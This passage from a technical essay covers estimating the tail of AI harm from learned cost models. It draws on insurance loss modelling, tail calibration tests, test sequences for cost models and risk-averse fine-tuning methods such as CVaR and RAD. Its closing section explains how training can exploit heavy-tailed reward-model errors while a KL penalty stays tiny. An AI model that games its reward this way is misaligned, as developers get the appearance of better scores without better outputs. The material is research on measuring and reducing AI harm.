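Setting this to 1% gives the 100-year loss. With one event a year, it is close to 100^ξ million dollars.

| ξ | 100-year loss, one event a year | 100-year loss, ten events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 million | $32 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1.5 | $1 billion | $31 billion |

Changing the tail index from its value in the first row to its value in the last multiplies the 100-year loss by 100, even if the developer has counted the events perfectly. Errors in the event rate also matter more when the tail index is higher. A tenfold error in λ changes the 100-year loss about threefold when ξ is 0.5, but more than thirtyfold when ξ is 1.5.

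Pairwise comparisons mainly help estimate q. With sampling weights and an anchor that marks where danger begins, they can show the share of outputs beyond it. They don't measure N, which the developer can read from usage logs. They also don't determine a, which depends on the reader's intentions, skills and materials, and on whether anyone else intervenes.

To help estimate damage, judges can rank descriptions of outcomes by severity, but the developer still needs anchors and an estimate of how often each amount of harm occurs. A developer who uses a cost model's score as the severity is in effect treating a storm's wind speed as its damage, and assuming that everyone lives in the same kind of house.

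The formula's assumption of independence is also optimistic. Insurers simulate storms instead of individual claims because one storm damages thousands of houses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of businesses at the same time.

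If damaging events are independent and average one a year, the chance of five or more in the same year is 0.4%. Suppose instead that the only source of damaging events is a flaw in a widely used model, which has a 1% chance each year of causing 100 of them. The average is still one a year. When events share a cause like this, the developer should simulate flaws, including new tricks for getting around safety training, and count the outputs each one affects.

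This raises the question of what counts as one event. The German wind data record peak gusts over 72 hours, a period that reinsurance contracts commonly use to separate one storm from the next. No such convention exists for AI incidents. If one flaw causes 60 deaths in 60 places over several months, it isn't obvious whether that is one incident or 60. The curve for the largest single loss depends on which count is used.

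### Collecting AI loss data

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, and governments to require disclosure of severe ones. Each entry would give the type of system and harm, the estimated loss and any known causes. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and so has an interest in a larger market, but the case for sharing data is sound. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, and a failing agent may keep producing plausible wrong answers that nobody notices. Insurers have also tended to keep loss data private for competitive advantage.

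Such a database would improve estimates of frequent, moderate losses much sooner than estimates of the tail. A developer that had one loss above $1 million each year would have 20 after two decades. If ξ is near 1, the standard error of its estimate from those 20 losses would be about 0.45, and the 95% interval would be wider than the range in the table. Pooling records from many companies would provide data faster, but it would mix coding assistants with medical chatbots, whose losses may follow different distributions.

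Insurance records also leave out some of the harm. A policy pays nothing for losses below the deductible and nothing beyond its limit, so claims records can miss small losses and understate the largest ones. Trout and colleagues note that insurers have no interest in diffuse harms to society for which nobody can sue. Measuring harm, and not just liability, therefore requires a wider set of records.

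### Borrowing a tail from another risk

A developer who can't wait for AI losses to accumulate can use the distribution of a similar risk. Cyberattacks and software failures are natural candidates, since one fault can hit many organizations. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find more than 150 events with several victims among cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Only four events in the data cost about a billion dollars or more, so Henderson and colleagues used the smaller events to estimate how quickly larger ones become rare.

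They measured size by the number of organizations that filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. A power law was statistically plausible, with events ten times larger being 5 to 7 times rarer. That corresponds to a ξ of about 1.2 to 1.4. They extrapolate that an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data would happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

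This is a useful starting point, but it extrapolates far beyond the data, and the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. One of the four billion-dollar events ranked seventh by victims, and Henderson and colleagues assume that events with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost. The number of organizations in the world is also finite, so the curve must eventually bend.

The choice of which risk to borrow a tail from can determine the result. In the example with one damaging event a year, the cyber tail gives a 100-year loss of roughly $230 million to $730 million. Ery and Koch's storm losses suggest a ξ of about 0.4, which would give $6 million. Cyber events seem a better match than storms for AI agents that run business software, because the failures can spread in similar ways, but they are a much worse match for an AI system that helps someone make a weapon.

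*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a more flexible version. The developer starts with data on a comparable process without AI, then adds a small probability of an extreme failure from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose that probability and the tail index, and the developer updates them as AI data arrive.

Perrier illustrates this with a simulated delivery business. When AI took over all three stages, the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units fell from 17% to 5%, but the average of the worst 5% of outcomes rose from 50 to 63. The simulation shows how AI could improve ordinary results while making the tail worse, but it isn't evidence that AI does so, because Perrier assumed the extreme failures when building it. Updating the model on new data won't quickly correct a bad assumption, because even years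 of ordinary deliveries provide almost no information about the size of a failure that hasn't happened.

### Pricing written scenarios

For harms that resemble nothing in the records, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, then commission the next scenario. The proposal aims to avoid what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst past event. Insurers who doubled the loss from Hurricane Hugo had only slightly relaxed that assumption.

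The estimates would fit into the five-storm table. If underwriters give one scenario a yearly chance of 1% and a loss of $300 million, and another a yearly chance of 0.2% and a loss of $2 billion, the yearly chance of losing at least $300 million is about 1.2%. But any catastrophe that nobody has written down gets a probability of zero. Churney and Ma make the same criticism of 1980s insurers, who tested their portfolios against a few chosen disasters and missed others that could have cost as much or more.

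Carpenter and colleagues answer that repeated rounds would gradually fill in the missing events. That should help, though nobody would know how much was still missing. Their main precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme, which gives insurers a detailed hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. This supports the idea that underwriters can estimate losses from a specific scenario, but the programme doesn't ask them how likely the attack is.

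Probabilities are harder to estimate because a detailed story almost never comes true exactly. An attack at a named street corner at 11 in the morning has practically no chance of happening, so the underwriters have to treat it as an example of a broader class of attacks. If two stories represent overlapping classes, the table counts some disasters twice. The agency would have to define the classes first, then use the stories to estimate the losses within each.

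### The lack of a stable loss history

All these methods face the objection that AI changes too fast for past losses to predict future ones. Trout and colleagues raise it themselves, reporting that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so loss tables will always be out of date. The worst incidents also seem to be getting more severe, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

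A second difficulty is that modellers can use physical laws to simulate storms nobody has seen, but have no comparable laws for AI harm. The Actuary notes that terrorism, lawsuits and the spread of disease depend less on physical laws than on "equations of notion", meaning how people think and behave. In the AI model, this applies most to the chance that someone acts on a dangerous output.

One reply is that hurricane losses had no stable history either, and modellers dealt with this by separating what had changed from what hadn't. Trout and colleagues cite an analysis in which AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But if the trend is right, λ doubles every year and the 100-year loss in the example grows by a factor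 of 2^ξ a year even if severity stays the same, so "100-year loss" can mean only a loss with a 1% chance this year.

Trout and colleagues also suggest using test results as "quasi-actuarial data". Tests can measure the current version of a system before it has caused any losses, which answers much of the objection for q. But the tests don't show what users will do with the outputs or how much damage will follow.

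The historical precedent is less convincing. Trout and colleagues say that insurers in the 1970s rated the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little data, and they credit inspections and specialist engineers. But serious nuclear accidents are so rare that this accuracy is hard to check. By their figures, the cycle of building a technology and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. They also expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI disasters above $50 billion, so even they don't claim that ordinary insurance methods work at the far end of the tail.

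The damage part probably changes more slowly than the rest. A week without patient records costs a hospital about the same whether an AI agent, a burglar or a burst pipe caused it, so older losses remain useful for estimating it. A developer can therefore reuse much of that part and remeasure N and q for each release. The chance that someone acts on a dangerous output has no comparable source of data, and it may rise quickly as AI agents begin to carry out the instructions themselves.

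## Tests that reveal an underestimated tail

The usual check on a cost model is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs that it orders correctly. Accuracy hardly depends on the tail. Suppose one held-out pair in 1,000 involves a severe output. A cost model that gets every such pair wrong scores only 0.1 percentage points lower than one that gets them all right. In a test of 10,000 pairs with accuracy near 75%, the standard error is 0.43 points, so the developer would not notice the difference.

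Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap. If the true gap in those severe pairs is 10 and the cost model shrinks it to 5, the order is still right, so accuracy doesn't change. The Bradley–Terry loss does depend on the gap, but it rises by only about 0.006 on the severe pairs, or six millionths on average over the whole test.

Any developer can solve the first problem by reporting accuracy separately for pairs of severe outputs. The second problem is harder because it affects every measure that averages over outcomes.

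### The Brehmer and Strokorb theorem

After anchoring the scores and weighting the outputs, a developer has a forecast of how harm is distributed. Statisticians grade such forecasts with scoring rules, which assign a penalty after each outcome. The developer then averages the penalties. A rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. Under the logarithmic rule, which is proper, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same rule applied to the winner of a comparison.

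Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate forecasts with different tail indices. For any margin, however small, some forecast with a much heavier tail than the truth has an expected penalty within that margin of the best possible. The theorem requires only that expected penalties are finite and that the allowed forecasts include a heavier-tailed distribution and its mixtures with the true one.

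The proof relies on a mixture of two distributions, in which a share λ of the values comes from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest from a light-tailed one. Far enough into the tail, nearly all values come from the heavy part. The mixture therefore has the heavy part's tail index ξ whether λ is a half or one in a billion, so the index jumps as soon as λ rises above zero.

The expected penalty can't jump in this way. If the mixture were the truth, the mixture forecast would have to score at least as well on average as the light one under a proper rule. Its gain on the share λ of outcomes from the heavy part would therefore have to offset any loss on the share 1 − λ from the light part. That gain is finite, so the loss is at most proportional to λ/(1 − λ), which goes to zero as λ does.

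Brehmer and Strokorb consider forecasts whose tail is too heavy, but their argument also applies to forecasts whose tail is too light. If outcomes come from the mixture and the forecast leaves out the heavy part, the extra penalty is at most λ times what it would be if every outcome came from the heavy part.

Suppose 99.9% of losses, in millions of dollars, follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the other 0.1% follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5 and σ = 1. A developer forecasts the exponential distribution alone. If all losses came from the Pareto distribution, the forecast's average logarithmic penalty would be 0.5 above the minimum. Because only 0.1% do, it is at most 0.0005 above. Yet the true chance that a loss exceeds $20 million is about one in 120,000, while the forecast puts it at one in 485 million, too low by a factor of 4,000. A test with 10,000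 losses has only an 8% chance of including one above $20 million.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules together doesn't help. The problem remains for newer forecasting methods. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists as a limitation that forecasts with similar expected penalties can have different tails.

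The theorem is a limited problem for developers because they mostly want ξ to calculate other quantities. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that high quantiles and the CVaR are easier to grade. A quantile has a suitable penalty by itself, and the CVaR has one if the forecaster also states the matching quantile. But they warn that these penalties can vary so much between outcomes that a sample of realistic size can't show which forecast is better.

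### Tail calibration

Instead of averaging over all outcomes, a developer can look only at those above a high threshold. Allen and colleagues call a forecast tail calibrated if it passes two checks as the threshold rises:

- Occurrence: the number of observed exceedances divided by the number the forecast implies should be close to 1. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast is too low.
- Severity: for each exceedance, the developer calculates the probability that the forecast gives to a smaller exceedance. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and too many near 1 suggest that the tail is too light.

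For example, if excesses over the threshold are forecast to be exponential with a mean of $1 million, an excess of $3 million gets a value of 0.95, the forecast probability of a smaller excess. Among 20 exceedances, about one should have a value above 0.95. The chance of five or more under a correct forecast is about 0.3%.

Allen and colleagues prove that correct counts at every sufficiently high threshold are enough when a single forecast covers all outputs. If the forecast differs from prompt to prompt, the developer needs both checks, because a cost model might imply the right total number of exceedances but assign the high risks to the wrong prompts. The real exceedances would then come from prompts with mild forecasts and be far larger than those forecasts imply.

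Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They compared two statistical corrections of the same raw forecasts, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a distribution from extreme value theory. The logistic version's average penalty was only about 1% lower, but its tail was too light, and it failed both checks at 10 and 15 millimetres of rain. The extreme-value version did much better on the checks, although it failed the severity check at 5 millimetres. The tests treat all the forecasts as independent, which exaggerates the evidence because one storm can hit many stations. The logistic version would probably fail even after allowing for this, because its p-values were too small to distinguish from zero.

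Testing forecasts at one threshold is not enough, because an error that is modest there can be serious further into the tail. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) calculated the occurrence ratio for forecasts made three days ahead. For a leading physics-based system, the ratio was 1.14 at the local 90th percentile of temperature but 1.48 for record-breaking heat, so a test at the 90th percentile alone would have missed the larger error. The AI model WeatherNext2 had a ratio of about 0.97 for records. A statistical correction of the physics-based forecasts improved their average penalties but overcorrected for records, giving a ratio of 0.72.

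A more flexible model doesn't necessarily have a better tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three increasingly flexible kinds of model on British wind speeds, and all three failed the check. Adding a penalty for tail errors to the training loss made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable. A developer who uses the check in training this way needs fresh data to run the check again.

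### Counting exceedances

The occurrence check compares the number of exceedances observed with the number forecast. Suppose a forecast implies 10 exceedances in a test and the developer observes 20. If the forecast is right and exceedances are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. The forecast is therefore almost certainly too low. If the forecast implies one exceedance and the developer observes two, the ratio is again 2, but the chance of two or more is 26%.

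The expected count also limits what the test can detect. With 10 expected exceedances, a developer who rejects the forecast at 16 or more has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 84% chance of noticing that the true rate is double the forecast. With one expected, the cutoff has to be four to keep the false-alarm rate from exceeding 5%, and the chance of noticing falls to 14%. It therefore makes sense to start at a threshold low enough for about 10 expected exceedances, and then check whether the ratio grows at higher thresholds.

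Exceedances that share a cause are weaker evidence that the tail was underestimated. Suppose the 20 exceedances came from four tricks for getting around safety training, each used five times, and the forecast of 10 exceedances corresponds to two tricks. If the forecast is right, the chance of seeing four or more tricks is 14%. Red-team samples need a different calculation because their outputs have unequal weights, which a plain count ignores.

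A test that finds no severe outputs still puts an upper limit on their rate. If each of n independent outputs has a probability p of being severe, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. After 10,000 outputs with none severe, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 severe outputs in a billion. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million such outputs.

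### Scoring only the largest observations

Counts at a few thresholds don't show which value of ξ fits best. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger compare values of ξ using scoring rules that the theorem doesn't rule out. They divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest, which serves as the threshold, and score only the ratios. If the three largest losses are 40, 20 and 16 million dollars and the next is 10 million, the ratios are 4, 2 and 1.6. For a heavy tail, the distribution of these ratios approaches a Pareto distribution that depends only on ξ. The threshold rises as the sample grows, so even a very rare heavy part of the distribution eventually makes up most of the scored observations.

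The method requires a heavy tail, independent observations from one distribution, and a k that grows with the sample while becoming a smaller share of it. The logarithmic rule then works for any positive ξ. The other common rule, the continuous ranked probability score, works only if ξ is below 1, and its standard confidence intervals require ξ below 0.5. Hill's estimator gives the value of ξ that does best under the logarithmic rule.

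The method also needs a lot of data. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger simulated losses with ξ = 1 and compared the candidate values 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the method did not reliably pick the right value. With 100,000, it always did for one type of distribution, but for another it did so only when k was a small share of the sample.

In a real set of 1,340 American car injury claims, ξ = 0.8 and ξ = 1 tied for the best fit. The average loss above a threshold is five times the threshold if ξ = 0.8, but infinite if ξ = 1. For claims without a lawyer, ξ = 0.5 fitted best, so using a single ξ for a mixture of different harms can be misleading.

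The developer has to anchor the scale before using this method, because adding 100 to every score of a cost model doesn't change any comparisons but moves all the ratios close to 1.

### An audit of best-of-N selection

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) looks for tail errors in reward models. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward score. With N = 64, nearly half of the returned responses come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model that is wrong only about that 1% could therefore do a lot of damage without losing much accuracy.

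The tail excess is the share of top-scored responses that are correct minus the share of all responses to the same prompt that are correct, averaged over prompts. If half of all responses are correct but only 30% of the top-scored ones are, the tail excess is −0.2, and choosing a top-scored response is worse than choosing at random. The scores are used only to rank the responses, so doubling or exponentiating them doesn't change the tail excess.

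Gui and colleagues calculated the tail excess for 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt and counted the top four as the tail. Of the 65 combinations, six had a negative tail excess, all in programming. With the worst-affected reward model, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random one. Incorrect programs with top scores tended to look more polished than other incorrect ones. They were longer, and more of them were valid code with documentation.

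To test whether the tail excess predicts failures, Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half. They used one half to calculate the tail excess and choose a limit on N, and the other half to check whether the limit improved the results. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 cases. The limit clearly helped in nine, eight of them in programming. When a case where the limit helped was paired with one where it didn't, the tail excess indicated a higher risk for the case where it helped in 98.3% of pairs.

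Plain ranking accuracy on the same task does almost as well, at 97.2%, and the difference could be due to chance. The six failing reward models ordered only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, so their failures were not confined to the tail. In a simulation, Gui and colleagues produced a reward model that ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly but still chose worse responses once N was large enough. Its errors were largest for the worst responses, so some of them got extremely high scores. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out large errors in the tail, although the real data contain no clear example of this.

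The audit needs a source of truth besides the reward scores. Gui and colleagues also tried to predict failures from the spread of the top scores alone, and did no better than guessing. The top scores can have the same spread whether they belong to excellent responses or to overrated ones. An automatic check can show which programs and mathematical answers are correct. For harm, the developer has to use specialists' judgements or records of outcomes. A second cost model trained on the same comparisons would be a poor substitute, because it would probably make many of the same errors.

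Even a good audit covers only the scores its sample reaches. An error confined to the top one in 10,000 scores has little effect until N is around 10,000, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of responses can rule out a failure at larger N. The audit also can't detect a cost model that ranks the responses to each prompt correctly but underestimates how much worse the worst ones are.

### A test sequence for a cost model

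No single test covers every step from comparisons to harm, so a developer needs several. The developer should choose the failure criteria before seeing results, as Zhou did with the gates for comparing tail shapes. If five independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a sound cost model will fail at least one of them about 23% of the time, so a narrow failure is a reason to repeat that test on fresh data.

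The easiest test to run is to recover a known tail from simulated comparisons. The developer assigns invented harms with a known ξ to a set of texts and simulates judges who choose by those harms but sometimes click the wrong button. The developer then runs the normal training and tail fitting on these choices, and repeats the whole process 20 times. The 95% interval for ξ should contain the true value in about 19 runs. The method fails if the interval contains the true value in 16 or fewer runs, which would happen only 1.6% of the time with a sound method. It also fails if the estimate is below the true value in 15 or more runs, since this would happen only 2% of the time with an unbiased method.

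This test can detect a penalty that shrinks large scores, training that stops too early, or too few comparisons between severe outputs. It does not check the simulation's assumptions, such as the link function or the judges' ability to recognize harm.

The second test uses real outputs. The developer removes the most severe ones from training, along with every comparison that involves them, and has the cost model predict their order. Specialists then judge, for example, 500 of these outputs in 250 separate pairs. Random guessing would get 140 or more pairs right only about 3% of the time, so the model fails if it gets fewer than 140 right. Passing shows only that the model does better than chance, so the developer should also compare the result with how often two specialists agree. A cost model whose scores depend mainly on alarming words will probably do badly. The test measures only order,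 so a model that orders the outputs correctly will pass even if all its distances are wrong.

To test the distances, the developer needs anchors that it didn't use to fit the harm function. It mixes several extreme cases of known severity in with ordinary outputs, so that judges can't identify them, and compares the predicted harms with the known ones. If five such cases all did more harm than predicted, the harm function fails the test, since this would happen only once in 32 times if each prediction were equally likely to be too high or too low. The function probably rises too slowly. But because the developer picked the cases, the test can't measure how often such harm occurs. It also doesn't cover harms beyond the largest anchor.

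The fourth test is to refit with another link function. Suppose a 75% majority corresponds to a doubling of harm. A single direct comparison with a 99.9% majority then implies 78 times as much harm under the logistic link, 24 times under the probit, and more than 10^95 times under the Cauchy. The developer should refit the harm function along with the scores. The test fails if an estimate that matters for a decision, such as the chance of more than 50 deaths, moves outside its original 95% interval. Agreement between the links is only mildly reassuring, because careless labels and harms that no judge recognizes affect the estimates under every link.

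The last test is to compare the forecast with later incidents. Before release, the developer writes down how many incidents it expects above each of several severity levels for a given amount of use, then counts the actual incidents after release. If 10 were expected, the forecast fails if 16 or more occur. This is the only one of the five tests that covers the whole chain, including the chance that someone acts on a dangerous output. A similar count showed that the forecast of "calculator hacking" by Williams and colleagues was far too low.

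When a forecast fails a check against the incident count, the count doesn't show which part of the forecast was wrong, which is one reason insurers also check storms, winds and damage separately. A forecast that is too low can also pass if many incidents go unreported or nobody traces them to the AI system. The expected number of the largest harms is so small, as with the imaginary system B, that even a tenfold underestimate would probably go unnoticed for years.

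## Training a model against the tail of a learned cost

Developers who have built and tested a cost model usually want to train with it too. Ordinary training lowers the average cost, which a rare disaster hardly affects. Several recent methods lower the worst costs instead. This can reduce rare harm, but these methods still rely on the cost model's scores, which contain errors and are related to actual harm by an unknown function.

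### From a limit on every response to a limit on the average

A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so Dai and colleagues couldn't guarantee a limit on the cost of every response. They instead limited the average cost to at most −d, where d is a safety margin that the developer chooses.

To enforce the limit, training maximizes

reward − multiplier × cost

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Dai and colleagues found that this adjustment balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed multipliers. But as the multiplier falls, training penalizes the cost of every response less, including the worst ones. They report that by the third round the model was already safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness rather than increasing it.

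### Averaging only the worst responses

CVaR leaves the good responses out of the average, so they can't offset the bad ones. For a cost C and a worst share a, it can be written as

CVaR = minimum over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / a }

The best η is the threshold where the worst share begins. For the 100 incidents in the first section, with a = 5%, it is 10,000 dollars. Three incidents exceed it by a total of 1,170,000 dollars, an average of 11,700 dollars across all 100. Dividing that average by 0.05 and adding the threshold gives 244,000 dollars, as before. The formula suits training because a response below the threshold adds nothing, and one above it adds its excess divided by a.

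In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version. In each round, the model generates a batch of responses. It trains on the whole batch at first, then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring responses, because a model that sees only failures early on has no successes to learn from.

One task was to finish a film review positively after a hostile opening. On the most hostile openings, GPT-2 trained this way had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. The spread between training runs was large, at 0.4 to 0.5. The gains on two toxicity tasks were smaller but much clearer relative to the spread. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text. These results show better average behaviour on the worst prompts, but they don't show that one-in-a-million responses became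 rarer.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared models trained on different shares of responses, counting from the worst. They scored responses with a public *Safe RLHF* cost model, reversing the sign so that higher is safer. The worst 20% of responses averaged 8.48 after training on the worst 10%, and 5.57 after training on the worst 90%. The first model also scored higher over the worst 80%, at 9.14 against 8.74, so the narrower focus had no visible drawback on this measure. The models had only 70 million parameters, and the paper lists its reliance on learned scores as a limitation. It also points out that there is no accepted procedure for choosing the share.

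Their objective takes the CVaR of the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. As with a plain average, the unknown prompt constants can't change which model is better. However, if only one prompt in 1,000 can draw out weapons instructions, that prompt gets only a thousandth of the weight. Pooling all responses before taking the worst share would give it more weight, but the prompt constants could then change which model is better.

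Neither version avoids the harm function. Here are two models whose responses differ only in the worst 10%:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best 90% of responses | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the next 9% | 4 | 3 |
| Score of the worst 1% | 4 | 8 |
| CVaR of the worst 10%, if harm equals the score | 4 | 3.5 |
| CVaR of the worst 10%, if harm is e raised to the score | 55 | 316 |

Training on the scores would favour model 2, which does nearly six times as much harm in its worst tenth if harm is exponential in the score. With H = e^(κS), the models' order switches at a κ of about 0.3. The earlier example, in which 75% of judges recognize a doubling of harm, had a κ of 0.63, so the switch doesn't require an unusually steep harm function.

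### Dominance and its relaxation

Chittepu and colleagues try to control the whole cost distribution with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It aims for first-order stochastic dominance over a reference model (the same language model before reinforcement learning), meaning that no quantile of the new model's cost is above the reference's. As in the earlier comparison of two systems, dominance holds under any increasing harm function, so exact dominance needs only the right order of outputs, including outputs from different prompts.

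Exact dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a relaxed constraint. Let Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) be the costs at quantile q for the two models. The constraint is

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ 10

This adds up the improvements across all quantiles. In practice, Chittepu and colleagues sample responses, estimate the quantiles, and smooth the total so that training can increase it step by step.

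The relaxed constraint is in score units, so it is no longer independent of the harm function. Doubling all the scores halves the improvement needed to meet the same requirement of 10, and exponentiating them makes the top quantiles dominate the total.

A more serious problem is that the constraint ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose 99% of the reference's responses have a cost of 0 and 1% have a cost of 20, while 99% of the new model's have a cost of −11 and 1% have a cost of 100. The improvements add up to 0.99 × 11, or about 10.9, so the new model passes even though its worst responses are much worse. A quantile that is worse than the reference's adds zero to the total and still adds zero after a small improvement, so the constraint does almost nothing to correct it during training.

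In this respect, RAD's constraint is weaker than the limit on average cost that it replaces. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so any model whose average falls by 10 has improvements of at least 10, but improvements of 10 don't guarantee that fall. The reference's average cost was about 0, and Chittepu and colleagues gave *Safe RLHF* a limit of −10 for comparison. The model in the example, with an average of −9.9, just misses that limit but passes RAD.

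RAD can also give the upper quantiles more weight. A weighted average of quantiles whose weights never decrease toward the worst outcomes is called a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the top 10% gives CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues prove that

fall in the risk measure = weighted improvements − weighted deteriorations

Weighting the tail narrows the gap in the guarantee but does not close it. Suppose the worst 10% of the reference's responses each cost 20. In the new model, 90% of that group cost 5 and the other 10% cost 200. The weighted improvements are 13.5, enough to pass, but CVaR has risen from 20 to 24.5.

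Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish, which they say typically happens as training converges. They report only the difference between the two sums. It favoured every RAD variant over the reference, so the measured risk fell, but parts of the tail could still have got worse. A developer can compute the deteriorations from the same samples, and could penalize them too.

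### Results on BeaverTails and HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. On BeaverTails prompts, the cost model used in training also judged which responses were safe. On HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two responses or declared a tie.

| Model | Safe on BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
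|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

The last three schemes weight all quantiles but favour the high ones. As designed, the CVaR version had lower costs in the worst tenth than *Safe RLHF* and a higher average cost. It was also less helpful by the reward model's scores, while the power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as *Safe RLHF*.

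HarmBench is the better test because the judge is independent of the cost model. The power version's lead is fairly convincing, since its win and loss rates had standard deviations of only 2 to 3 points across three training runs. The CVaR version's lead of 3.7 points is smaller than the variation between its runs. The version with equal weights did no better than *Safe RLHF*, as expected if its constraint is no stricter. All of these rates are based on which response looks worse, so a model could win most comparisons and still produce a catastrophic answer.

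There is also some doubt about the scores, because Chittepu and colleagues write both that they followed the *Safe RLHF* procedure and that they used the plain Bradley–Terry loss. If they left out the safety labels, the comparisons don't determine the threshold between safe and unsafe or the constant added to all the scores for a given prompt. Those constants matter because RAD pools costs across prompts.

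### Preference games

Training can also use comparisons directly, without scores. In a preference game, the model's reward is the probability that a judge prefers its response to an opponent's, usually a copy of the model. Training usually maximizes the average reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average over the opponent's responses with CVaR or entropic risk, which gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes.

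Horwitz and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with three severity grades. A model won a comparison only if a language model preferred its response and a learned cost model rated it safer. They then averaged the win rate over the 12.5% of prompts where each model did worst.

On randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-trained model won 37.1% of these comparisons, and its ordinary counterpart won 27.1%. On prompts with the most severe violations, they won 60.9% and 57.2%, a difference smaller than the spread between results. The other three models trained with the same basic algorithm did slightly worse than the ordinary one on these severe prompts. The evaluation used 100 samples, so the worst 12.5% is about a dozen. Horwitz and colleagues call the overall picture "unambiguous", which seems too strong for the severe prompts.

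Even a clear result would concern a different tail from that of actual harm. A model that loses a comparison because it made a rude remark gets the same zero as one that loses because it gave instructions for making a nerve agent. A learned cost model also determines which response is safer, so a harm it can't detect doesn't count as a loss.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Training can also push a model toward outputs that exploit errors in the scores. Developers usually try to prevent this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities P have moved from the original ones Q:

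KL = Σ P·log(P/Q)

Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Suppose the original model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t², so ξ is 0.5. Suppose also that the extreme rewards are errors on worthless outputs.

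1. The new model behaves as before, except that it produces rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs instead of one in a million. These rewards average 2,000, so they add about 20 to the average reward. The KL divergence is 0.08.
2. Alternatively, it produces rewards above 100,000 in one output in 10,000 instead of one in 10 billion. The average again rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.001.
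3. By going further out, the model can keep the gain while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Nearly all its outputs are unchanged, so it is hardly any more useful than before.

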